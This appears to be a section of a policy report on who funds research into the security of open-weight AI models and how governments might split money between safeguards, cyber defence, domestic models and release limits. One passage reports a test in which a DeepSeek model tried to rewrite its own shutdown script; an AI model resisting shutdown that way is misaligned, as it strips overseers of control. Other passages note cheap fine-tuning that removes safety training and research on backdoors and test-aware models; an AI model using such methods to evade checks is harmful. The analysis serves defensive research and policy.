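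Outsiders can't easily tell how much companies spend on research into the security risks of open models. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists OpenAI teams including those for pretraining safety and robustness, but such teams can work on closed models as well as open ones. An online table from the same project, Shallow Review, lists "most of the industry" as the funder of work on adjusting models after pretraining and gives no estimate of staff numbers.

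*Beyond the Binary* argues that developers who choose to release open weights should accept the cost of safeguards as part of that choice. It also calls for research on safeguards designed for open release.

Thinking Machines pays outsiders to do some of this research. After releasing two open-weight models, Inkling and Inkling-Small, the company described its grants in *Announcing Safety Research Grants*. They are named funding, although researchers get credits for Tinker, the company's fine-tuning service, instead of cash. Several of the suggested questions are close to the open problems that Casper and colleagues list:

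- Can fine-tuning improve a model's defensive hacking skills without improving its offensive skills as much?
- Can a filter find hazardous training data at scale without throwing away harmless science?
- Can safeguards survive both deliberate tampering and ordinary fine-tuning?
- How quickly do safeguards weaken as an attacker spends more time, data or computing?

Other suggestions, such as studying models that cheat to earn a reward during training, apply equally to closed models. The company also welcomes negative results on tamper resistance, which helps correct the habit of publishing only defences that seem to work.

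A full grant could cover hundreds of attacks on existing safeguards, since some cost less than $100 in computing. But researchers can't spend credits on salaries or use a fine-tuning service to train a filtered model from scratch. The company hasn't announced a total budget. It has a commercial reason to offer credits, since they introduce researchers to its product and probably cost it less than their face value.

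### Does the Open Secure AI Alliance commit any money?

Nvidia launched the Open Secure AI Alliance on 27 July 2026 to develop open security tools for AI. Campus Technology's *Tech Industry Leaders Launch Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) counted 37 inaugural partners. The list in Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* has since grown to more than 120, including Amazon, Microsoft, Hugging Face, Mozilla and EleutherAI.

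The alliance's launch announcement mentions no budget or grants. Members contribute software and expertise instead. Nvidia offered models, data and a framework that makes AI agents easier to test and audit. Microsoft is contributing a system in which several AI agents look for software bugs, and HPE is working on standards for verifying an agent's identity. Nvidia also called on companies and governments to invest in shared datasets, evaluation tools and attack simulators.

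Most of these contributions protect the software around a model or help security teams use AI. Hugging Face's Safetensors is more relevant to the risks of open models because it is a data-only format for weights. None of the announced contributions is designed to stop people from removing a model's safeguards, so the alliance's work is best classed as related.

On 2 September the Open Secure AI Alliance, founded by NVIDIA, moved to the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that hosts open-source projects, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *NVIDIA-Founded Open Secure AI Alliance Moves to Linux Foundation* (2026). One of the alliance's projects, the Shared AI Findings Exchange, was still a proposal in September. It would collect confidential reports of AI incidents and near misses, notify the people affected, and turn repeated failures into tests and security rules. These reports could help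 public funders, who have little data on how often a compromised model harms its user.

The alliance also lacks some important developers. StorageReview's *NVIDIA’s Open Secure AI Alliance Launches With 35+ Members* notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic did not join at the launch. Moonshot, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba are missing from Nvidia's longer list too. If the exchange found a flaw in a popular Chinese base model, it would have to persuade a company outside the group to fix it.

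### What philanthropies pay for

Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project* describes Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, as the largest philanthropic funder of this kind of research. Transformer, which gets most of its funding from Coefficient Giving, estimated that the philanthropy spent about $12 million on technical alignment and oversight work in 2024. The Alignment Project, a government-led pool, began in July 2025 with £15 million (about $20 million). This was more than Coefficient Giving's estimated spending for 2024, although the pool's grants could run for up to two years.

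Researchers studying open models can apply for some of Coefficient Giving's money. It has asked for proposals to plant backdoors in models and test whether standard safety methods find or remove them. It also wants better ways to erase a model's knowledge of dangerous subjects such as virology. Both problems are especially important for open models, but the grants could also fund work that mainly helps closed models.

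The philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving gave two Oxford researchers, Lin Li and Yarin Gal, $371,000 for related work on making language models harder to manipulate with hostile or unexpected prompts, according to the University of Oxford's *Lin Li and Yarin Gal awarded $371k grant*. Their method disturbs a model's internal activity during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. The grant is nearly as large as NSF's federal AIGIS award for the open-model supply chain.

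AI developers and philanthropies set up another source of money, the AI Safety Fund, in late 2023 with more than $10 million. The contributors were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI, Schmidt Sciences, the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists 11 projects chosen from over 100 proposals. They shared more than $5 million, an average of about $460,000 each.

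None of the 11 titles mentions open models, tampering or backdoors. Several projects measure whether AI could help with biological or cyber attacks, which is useful for judging any model before release. FAR.AI, a nonprofit research group, is studying the gap between language models' safety and their adversaries' abilities. Its experiments may well include open models, but the project's title isn't specific to them, so the fund counts as related.

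Schmidt Sciences, a philanthropy that supports scientific research, backs both the AI Safety Fund and the Alignment Project. The funds publish combined totals, which don't show how much Schmidt Sciences gave to either.

### What universities can do without help

Universities support research with the time of their permanent staff and their own computers, which is enough for many studies of tampering. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a team that undid the safety training of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model with less than $200 of computing. Another team needed only about a hundred examples to remove a model's safeguards. Such studies would probably have happened with very little outside money.

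Studying a model's training is much harder to afford. Scaling up the $40,000 estimate for one *Deep Ignorance* run to a model with ten times as many parameters, trained on ten times as much text, gives:

*$40,000 × 10 × 10 = $4 million*

Training an unfiltered version for comparison doubles the cost to $8 million, which would have taken most of the AI Safety Fund's original budget. A university can avoid the cost if a developer has already published both versions, but few developers have a reason to publish a more dangerous model just for comparison.

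OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* acknowledges the difference in resources. The company argues that leading developers are better placed to do research that needs advanced models and a lot of computing, while independent teams are important for theory and for testing different assumptions. OpenAI has an interest in presenting its laboratory as indispensable, but the difference in resources supports its point about training. Its argument is weaker for tests of tampering, because an outside team needs the model's weights and a rented server much more than the developer's help.

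To reduce the gap, Thinking Machines suggests that researchers test whether cheap experiments can predict how safeguards will behave as computing increases. If they can, universities could study small models and leave only the final tests to someone with a large computer. Filtering for proteins and the methods in *DETER* both gave different results as models grew, so researchers would have to check that small experiments are reliable.

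### The Alignment Project

The Alignment Project is the main example of governments, companies and philanthropies pooling their money. UK AISI launched it on 30 July 2025 with just over £15 million. The first backers included the Canadian government's AI safety institute, the research organisation CIFAR, Schmidt Sciences, Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Halcyon Futures and the Safe AI Fund. Two British public bodies, UK Research and Innovation and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, also contributed.

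By February 2026 the total had reached £27 million. OpenAI provided £5.6 million of the increase, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That was nearly half of the increase and about a fifth of the total. The other new backers were Microsoft, the Australian government's AI Safety Institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

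The project attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. UK AISI shortlisted 101 and funded 60, so about one application in 13 succeeded. The winners came from eight countries, according to the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. If the whole £27 million went to these projects, the average grant was about £450,000, more than twice the Challenge Fund's maximum. Grants usually ranged from £50,000 to £1 million.

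CIFAR's *Fonds d’alignement demande de propositions* (2025) covers research on how to build systems that don't attempt dangerous actions, and how to stop those that do. It divides this research into 11 areas, including complexity theory, economics, cognitive science, interpretability and monitoring. None is about open models.

UK AISI's announcement doesn't say how many of the 60 projects concern open models. It describes three projects, and none is about their security:

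- LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is building a system that tracks where web data came from and how trustworthy it is.
- Economists from Yale, MIT and elsewhere are studying rules and incentives for controlling AI.
- Stanford physicists are trying to make the results of training more predictable.

Stanford MS&E's *MS&E faculty among AI Alignment Project awardees* describes two more projects, on the mathematics of misalignment and on the data that models need to learn people's preferences. A sixth, at the ELLIS Institute Tübingen (2026), is about models that behave differently when they recognise a test. The institute will publish its tools as open source, but the project isn't a study of open-model security. Six projects are too few to conclude that none of the other 54 covers open-model security.

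LawZero's work on the origins of data could help developers detect poisoned text. The fund's rules also allowed work on software and hardware security if applicants linked it to the risks the fund covers. A team could have proposed a study of backdoors, but the call was a poor fit for research on criminals who remove a model's safeguards. The £27 million therefore belongs in the related class.

| Who pays | Programme | Sum | Class |
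|---|---|---|---|
| Thinking Machines | Safety Research Grants | Up to $50,000 in credits per grant; no published total | Named |
| Developers of open models | Tests and safeguards for their own releases | Not established | Named in effect |
| Members of the Open Secure AI Alliance | Shared tools, models and file formats | No sum announced | Related |
| Coefficient Giving | Call for proposals that includes backdoors and unlearning | Not established | Eligible |
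| Coefficient Giving | Oxford grant on hostile prompts | $371,000 | Related |
| Four developers and several philanthropies | AI Safety Fund | Over $10 million | Related |
| Governments, companies and philanthropies | Alignment Project | £27 million | Related |

UK AISI first planned a second round of *The Alignment Project* for summer 2026, but later told applicants that a similar programme was unlikely that year. The institute still expects to offer other academic grants.

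### What pooling adds

Pooling money pays for more research. At the average grant size, OpenAI's contribution would fund about 12 extra projects. Pooling also lets one team of reviewers serve many funders. OpenAI cited UK AISI's large supply of expert-reviewed proposals as a reason for contributing, and it did not have to set up its own grant programme.

Access to computing may help universities more than cash does. Successful applicants could ask for cloud computing from Amazon Web Services and other providers, and for dedicated hardware if their work needed extra security, as research on hazardous data or deliberately weakened models would. UK AISI says the computing allows experiments "beyond typical academic reach".

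Some of the other rules suit universities less well. UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) ruled out equipment meant mainly for use after a project ends, so a university could not use its grant to build a computer cluster for long-term use. The money could support doctoral students during a project, but not for a full four-year degree. Universities still have to find long-term funding for people and equipment.

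Combining many kinds of funder also makes it harder to share results. Nonprofits and academics usually received grants, while companies could receive investment in exchange for shares. The researchers own any inventions, though the project gets a free worldwide licence to use them. Limits on publication depend on the funder and the type of project, and an investor may want to keep a promising safeguard private.

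### Do closed-model developers influence the research?

OpenAI and Anthropic favour closed models for their most advanced systems, while Nvidia, Meta and Hugging Face favour open ones, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*. However, OpenAI has also released gpt-oss, an open model, and Meta has closed ones. A company that sells access to closed models may have reason to influence research on open models, because evidence of their dangers could lead governments to restrict its competitors, and better safeguards could make those competitors more attractive to customers.

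Supporters of open models have interests too. Nvidia sells the chips that people use to run them, and it warned when announcing its alliance that blanket restrictions would weaken defenders. A government that took its research agenda from the alliance might hear a lot about open models as defensive tools and much less about tamper resistance. Governments would need advice from both sides and from people with no stake in either.

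There is little evidence that company money distorted the Alignment Project's first round. UK AISI published its research areas in July 2025 and closed applications in September, months before it announced OpenAI's contribution. OpenAI says its money did not influence the selection process and only increased the number of approved projects that could go ahead. The timing makes this believable, but it is weaker evidence about Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, which were backers from the start.

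The project has other links to the companies. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* points applicants to lists of ideas from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and the nonprofit Redwood Research. One of the project's expert advisers, Sydney Levine, works at Google DeepMind, and another, Zico Kolter of Carnegie Mellon University, joined OpenAI's board in 2024. Good advisers with no company ties would be hard to find in such a small field. These links could still unintentionally narrow the agenda, because people tend to recommend the problems they know best.

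UK AISI says it deliberately chose areas that AI safety researchers underrate, which suggests it did more than copy the companies' lists. The lack of an area for open models is also weak evidence of company influence, because the institute studies tamper-resistant training and ways of tracing modified models separately in its safeguards research.

UK AISI adopted several rules to keep its funding decisions fair. Staff considered conflicts of interest from the first stage, and a research sponsor who helped an applicant improve a proposal could not sit on the final panel. Applicants also had to declare money from other sources.

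Each funder could score applications by its own criteria and set its own terms, according to UK AISI's *How to apply*. A company could therefore decline to support research that might help a competitor, without giving that as the reason. Another funder could still pay for the project, so the risk is greatest when one company supplies most of the money or the only suitable computing.

The AI Safety Fund has a more direct conflict of interest. The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, originally managed the fund, but the institute announced in June 2025 that it was closing. The Frontier Model Forum, whose founding members are the four developers that contributed to the fund, now runs it, so an industry body chooses which research to support, including work that may criticise its members or help their rivals. The forum describes a rigorous review process, and the list of winners shows no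 obvious favouritism.

Organizations that run pooled funds could reduce these problems fairly cheaply when they fund open-model research. They could publish which funder paid for each grant, keep companies out of decisions about their competitors' products, and guarantee that researchers can publish unwelcome results. They could also put company money into a shared fund that an independent board controls, so that no company can choose which projects its money supports.

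### Does public money attract private money or replace it?

The Alignment Project's growth shows that companies and philanthropies are willing to contribute to a government-led programme, but not how much extra research the government caused. Private funders supplied some of the original £15 million, and the later backers included a government institute, so dividing the added £12 million by the original £15 million would not give the private money attracted per public pound.

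It's also unclear what the private funders would have done otherwise. OpenAI describes its grant as complementing its internal alignment research, but it might have given the same money to independent researchers through another scheme. An invented example shows why this matters. Suppose a government puts £10 million into a pool and companies add £8 million, but the companies would have spent £5 million of that on similar research anyway. The pool has attracted only £3 million. If philanthropies then decide that the field has enough money and move £4 million elsewhere, total spending rises by:

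*£10 million + £3 million − £4 million = £9 million*

The government would have added less to the field than it spent, even though the pool seemed to bring in an extra 80p for every public pound. That need not be a failure if the philanthropies moved their £4 million to tamper resistance because alignment research now had other support. Open-model security would then benefit, even though the programme did not mention it.

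A shortage of researchers can also limit the effect of new money. If every suitable scientist already has a grant, another fund will mostly raise salaries or move people between projects. The Alignment Project's 800 applications suggest that many people wanted to do the work, but UK AISI judged only 101 proposals good enough to develop further. The number of applications alone therefore can't show how many good projects lacked money.

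Public money seems less likely to replace private money in research expressly on open-model safeguards, because so little private funding exists. The known exceptions are developers' work on their own releases and Thinking Machines' credits. A public grant for salaries would complement those credits, which do not cover salaries. A grant that paid OpenAI or Moonshot to test its next open release would be more likely to replace money the company would have spent anyway.

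These expectations are reasonable, but nobody seems to have tested them for AI security grants. The Alignment Project could provide some evidence if, in a year or two, UK AISI asked the teams behind the 41 shortlisted proposals it turned down whether they found other money, reduced the project or gave it up.

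## Should the money go to safeguards or to something else?

To address these risks, a government could fund research on safeguards inside models, defend people against models that have no safeguards, pay for safer open models at home, or limit who can get a model's weights. Cyber defence depends least on what foreign developers do, but it offers little protection against biological weapons or abusive images.

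### The case for safeguards inside models

A safeguard in a model's weights is in every copy of the model, including one on a laptop with no internet connection. A method that lasted could protect people from every later model whose developer used it, without those people having to do anything. Apart from making safeguards last, the main difficulty is that developers have to adopt them, and anyone who wants to misuse a model will choose one without them.

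Partial adoption of safeguards therefore helps less than it seems to. Suppose Moonshot had given Kimi K3.1 Pro a perfect safeguard and no other developer had followed. By Raschka's estimates, Amazon's Ergo was 84 days further behind the best closed models than K3.1 Pro was. Attackers could have switched to Ergo, so the safeguard would have set them back by at most 84 days, or less if another unprotected model scored between the two.

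Research on supply-chain risk can help even without wide adoption. A hospital that checks a model for backdoors before installing it is safer even if no other hospital does the same. Tamper resistance, by contrast, works only if nearly all the leading developers of open models adopt it, and most of those developers are Chinese.

### Would Chinese developers adopt them?

Leading Chinese AI companies have a poor record of publishing safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine of these companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). SemiAnalysis found published safety results for 31 of the models, and for only nine by the time of launch. The companies may have run other tests privately, but outsiders cannot tell which safeguards the models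 without published results have.

DeepSeek went further on 3 December 2026, when it published a policy on releasing its models. Approval to offer a model online will no longer count as approval to publish its weights, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). DeepSeek will compare each new model with the best open and closed ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control.

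| Tier | Model's ability in a risk area | What DeepSeek requires before publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open model | Standard safety procedures |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, measures to reduce the risk, tests without outer filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Committee approval and evidence that the remaining risk is safely below DeepSeek's limits |

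If the risk is too high, DeepSeek can pause the release, choose another version or remove the dangerous abilities, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Publicly funded research could help most with removing those abilities. A team that needs its committee's approval has a reason to want a filtering method that works.

The policy also has weaknesses. DeepSeek will test models without its server-side filters, but this is a milder test than training a model to be dangerous, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. The limits depend on expert judgement, and DeepSeek doesn't promise to publish its full analysis. Because the tiers are relative, a rival's dangerous open model would make it easier for DeepSeek to release one nearly as capable. 刘 (2026) reports in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* that the committee draws its members from the company's own teams and invites outside experts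 only when necessary. 刘 also questions whether companies will keep such commitments when they conflict with commercial interests.

DeepSeek's policy shows that Chinese developers will use outside work, since it refers to categories of unacceptable risk from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. About a week before DeepSeek published the policy, Concordia AI reported that one of DeepSeek's models tried to rewrite its own shutdown script in 40% of tests without the provider's filters, and in 12% with them. The timing doesn't prove that the test led to the policy. Even so, a Western funder that wants Chinese companies to adopt its results should consider working with Chinese research institutions as well as publishing papers.

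Developers are also unlikely to accept a safeguard that makes a model noticeably worse, because the benefits of releasing it openly depend on people wanting to use it. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) says open releases bring Chinese start-ups attention, investment and staff. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) describes a strategy of giving weights away and selling the services around them. Developers might accept a safeguard that adds less than 1% to the computation used in training, as the filter in *Deep Ignorance* did.

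Foreign governments could give developers another reason to build in safeguards. In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) proposes mandatory safety testing for Chinese models, as for any others. If a large market required evidence of tamper resistance before businesses could use a model, a developer that wanted to sell services there would have to add the safeguard before release. Criminals would ignore the rule, but the weights they downloaded would have the same safeguard.

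The Chinese government could have the most influence, because it can stop companies from releasing weights. In July, President Xi Jinping called for both openness and "security and controllability", and Webster thinks officials haven't yet decided how to balance the two. Webster doubts that fear of dissidents would lead to a crackdown, since China already monitors its internet closely, but thinks cyber threats to Chinese interests might. Tests showing that open models endanger Chinese networks could therefore do more to encourage adoption of safeguards than appeals to protect Americans would.

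### Defending people against unprotected models

Fist argues that testing models before release won't stop dangerous abilities from spreading, because another developer will soon publish a model with the same abilities. The early warnings he wants from American AI companies are part of what he calls "pre-deployment hardening", in which those companies use their lead to prepare defences. For hacking, it would work roughly like this:

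1. A company gives warning that its new model has better hacking skills.
2. The company uses the model to search widely used software for flaws, including the free code libraries on which much other software depends.
3. Programmers fix the flaws, and organisations install the fixes before attackers get a similar model.

Fist suggests that NIST and CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, develop standard procedures for this. The time available depends on how far open models lag behind, which UK AISI put at four to seven months for hacking. Any time the company keeps its model private adds to that.

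Whether that is long enough depends on how quickly organisations install fixes. If they repair half of the remaining vulnerable systems in every period of length *h*, the share still vulnerable after time *t* is:

*share still vulnerable = 2^(−t/h)*

The table applies this to an invented case with 10,000 vulnerable systems.

| Time taken to repair half of the remaining systems | Still vulnerable after 4 months | Still vulnerable after 7 months |
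|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 625 | 78 |
| 3 months | About 3,970 | About 1,980 |

In this example, a government would gain more by speeding up repairs than by delaying open models for three months. With the delay, slow repairs still leave about 1,980 systems exposed, while fast repairs without it leave only 625.

Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a report for CNAS, makes the case for public funding of cyber defence. Much of the software that everyone uses is open-source code, often maintained by a few volunteers. When researchers found a serious flaw in Log4j, a small tool inside countless applications, organisations around the world had to rush to repair it. Withers wants NSF, DARPA and IARPA to fund work such as:

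- AI systems that keep working when attackers try to mislead them;
- ways for organisations to analyse their security data together without revealing it to each other;
- software that can prove that a program lacks certain kinds of flaw;
- automatic translation of old code into programming languages that prevent common memory errors.

Money for these defences would count as related funding, because they also work against closed models and human hackers. They would be useful even if no foreign developer adopted any safeguards.

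The strongest objection comes from Withers, who thinks AI may end up helping attackers more than defenders. Defenders have to protect every system, and running the best models on all of them may cost too much, while an attacker can concentrate on one weak point. Attackers can also tolerate more mistakes, because a criminal whose attack fails can try again, whereas a faulty automatic repair could shut down a hospital. Withers doesn't think this outcome is inevitable, and argues that research can shift the balance.

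Organisations also don't use the defences they already have. In 2007, the nonprofit MITRE listed 13 "unforgivable" software flaws that developers should easily have found and prevented. MITRE still considers most of them dangerous and persistent. New research can't help much if nobody applies it, so some of the money might do more good paying people to repair old software.

Hardening also works much better against hacking than against other kinds of misuse. A software update can't protect people from a new biological virus. For biology, *Beyond the Binary* recommends closer control of laboratory equipment, materials and sensitive databases, because someone with dangerous instructions still needs the means to follow them. Defenders can do even less about synthetic sexual images, which harm the victim as soon as someone shares them. Safeguards inside models would therefore be most valuable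 for these harms, although filtering has not yet worked reliably for abusive content.

### Paying for safer domestic models

Governments could also pay domestic developers to build open models, on the theory that people will use open models anyway and should have a trustworthy choice. In a joint report on Chinese models published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that American companies already use them widely. The report attributes this to price, customisation and good performance, and says the United States has no competitive open alternative. The chairmen compare this to the spread of telecoms equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which took years and billions of dollars to remove from American networks.

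The first of the report's five headings for recommendations is "Build the American Alternative". Another covers stronger defences, but none is specifically about research on safeguards inside models.

#### What Genesis and the Ai2 award require

The Genesis Open Models Initiative is one attempt to build such models. The U.S. Department of Energy (2026) launched it in August to produce open-weight models for scientific research. The department is developing the first, Genesis-Science-1, with the American company Arcee. It asks that any existing model offered to the initiative have "transparent provenance". This would make a compromised model easier to trace, but the call for contributions doesn't mention backdoors, tampering or misuse.

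The initiative also asks universities, companies and laboratories to contribute training data and tests. U.S. Department of Energy reviewers assess applications in five stages: scientific fit, rights and handling, readiness of experts and evaluations, technical integration, and final selection. No stage is specifically about security, though reviewers could consider it in several of them. In the first round, applications to supply data for the main phase of training closed on 14 August, and successful applicants had to deliver their data by 28 August. That left little time to check large datasets for poisoned examples.

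Filtering may also conflict with the purpose of a science model. It works best when it removes whole technical fields, but Genesis lists biology among the subjects its models should serve. One solution would be to publish a filtered version and give approved researchers controlled access to the unfiltered one.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is receiving $152 million from NSF and Nvidia to create open models for science. The funding doesn't commit Ai2 to any security research.

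Adding a security requirement would be fairly cheap. One per cent of the Ai2 award, $1.52 million, would cover the computing costs of 19 pairs of filtered and unfiltered models, at the earlier estimate of $40,000 per training run on the scale of *Deep Ignorance*. Staff and testing would cost more, but Ai2 already trains models.

#### Would American leadership spread safeguards?

Hedlin argues that American leadership in open models would make the whole field safer. He points out that the United States has many AI safety researchers and an estimated 75% of the world's computing capacity. American developers could build new safeguards into popular models and share the methods with China, much as the United States shared nuclear safety technology with the Soviet Union and later Russia. Leadership could also help diplomacy, because proposed joint rules would look less like an attempt to hold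 China back if they applied to American models too.

Models pass some of their properties on to the versions adapted from them, so if the American developers who now adapt Chinese models started from a filtered American one instead, their versions would also begin without the hazardous knowledge.

The weakness in this argument is that the people most likely to misuse a model are the least likely to switch to a safer one. A good American alternative would protect a company worried about hidden behaviour in a Chinese model, but a criminal could keep using the Chinese model. If the American model's safeguards failed, the subsidy might give attackers a more capable tool.

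As well as a purchase commitment, Hedlin suggests preferential purchasing, in which government agencies favour secure American open models when they need to customise a model or run it themselves. This looks like the better place to start, because agencies could require a record of the training data, a scan for backdoors and independent tampering tests for models they were going to buy anyway.

### Limiting release or access

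The remaining option is to keep the most dangerous models from becoming public. This is the only approach that could reliably protect people from an ability that nobody knows how to remove or defend against. It needs less research money than the others but is the hardest to apply across borders.

Export controls can do little once the weights are public. For example, a US rule from January 2025, no longer in force, required a licence to export the weights of the most advanced closed models but did not cover open-weight models, according to the law firm Perkins Coie. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, published by Lawfare, that export controls can still work, but only at the right "chokepoints".

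Restrictions on closed models can also make open ones more attractive. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to give any foreign person access to two closed models, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone. The department later reversed its decision, but a separate Lawfare article describes a lasting loss of trust and notes that even Palantir, an American defence contractor, urged customers to use open-weight models to "control their fate".

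Advanced chips are a more practical chokepoint, because a developer needs many of them to train a large model. Fist considers chip controls the main obstacle, and perhaps the only one, to China catching up with the United States. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) agrees that controls limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still produced highly competitive open models, partly because developers can make their methods more efficient. Controls may also encourage companies to release open models. Webster notes that Chinese companies with too few chips struggle to serve users while training their next models, which gives them one reason to publish the weights.

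*Beyond the Binary*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, proposes graded release instead of a choice between open and closed. Developers would still publish the weights of most models. If a model exceeded a risk threshold but was valuable to science, only approved researchers could download it, as with sensitive medical data. Other researchers could run experiments on it in a sandbox without being able to copy the weights. Developers would not release a model if they couldn't do so safely.

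Downloads by approved researchers carry a risk of leaks. If 500 people each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking the weights in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be:

*1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%*

A sandbox reduces this risk, but researchers could study tampering in it only if it let them fine-tune the model. If a government paid for a secure facility where outsiders could tamper with models before their weights became public, that would be named funding. The facility would also combine two of the options, since researchers could test the safeguards while the developer could still withhold the model.

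The main objection to graded release is that one company's caution doesn't bind its competitors. *Beyond the Binary* gives an example from 2025, when Anthropic judged that its closed model Opus 4 might help people make weapons, and DeepSeek published an open model that scored higher on a general index, though the index didn't measure weapons risk. DeepSeek's new policy is a form of graded release, so the idea now has some support in China. But it would have little effect unless Moonshot and Alibaba followed similar rules.

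Limits on open models would also affect defenders. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argues for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools can spread widely. A licensing scheme could face a legal challenge in the United States. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) considers it unclear whether weights count as speech, and recommends that any such scheme include free-speech protections in case they do.

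### The facts that should decide the budget

The best mix of spending depends on four facts that governments can try to measure.

| Question | Evidence so far | How the answer should affect spending |
|---|---|---|
| How long do safeguards hold? | With suitable data, attackers can reverse filtering in small models for under $100 of computing | If large models prove much harder to tamper with, safeguards deserve more money |
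| How fast do open models catch up? | Four to seven months for hacking | A longer gap makes hardening more useful, while a very short one leaves little time for it |
| Who adopts the results? | Moonshot has filtered some training data, and DeepSeek has announced release rules | If most developers won't adopt safeguards, more should go to defence |
| How quickly can defenders patch? | Some well-known kinds of flaw have persisted since 2007 | If patching is slow, paying for repairs may do more good than finding new flaws |

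Adoption matters as much as technical success. Suppose a £10 million research programme has a 20% chance of producing a safeguard that lasts, and there is a 30% chance that all the important developers would then adopt it. To break even, a success would have to prevent harm worth:

*£10 million / (0.2 × 0.3) ≈ £167 million*

Doubling the chance of either adoption or technical success would halve this figure, but adoption may be easier to improve. A funder could pay for translations, free software and tests on popular Chinese models, and could involve Chinese researchers from the start.
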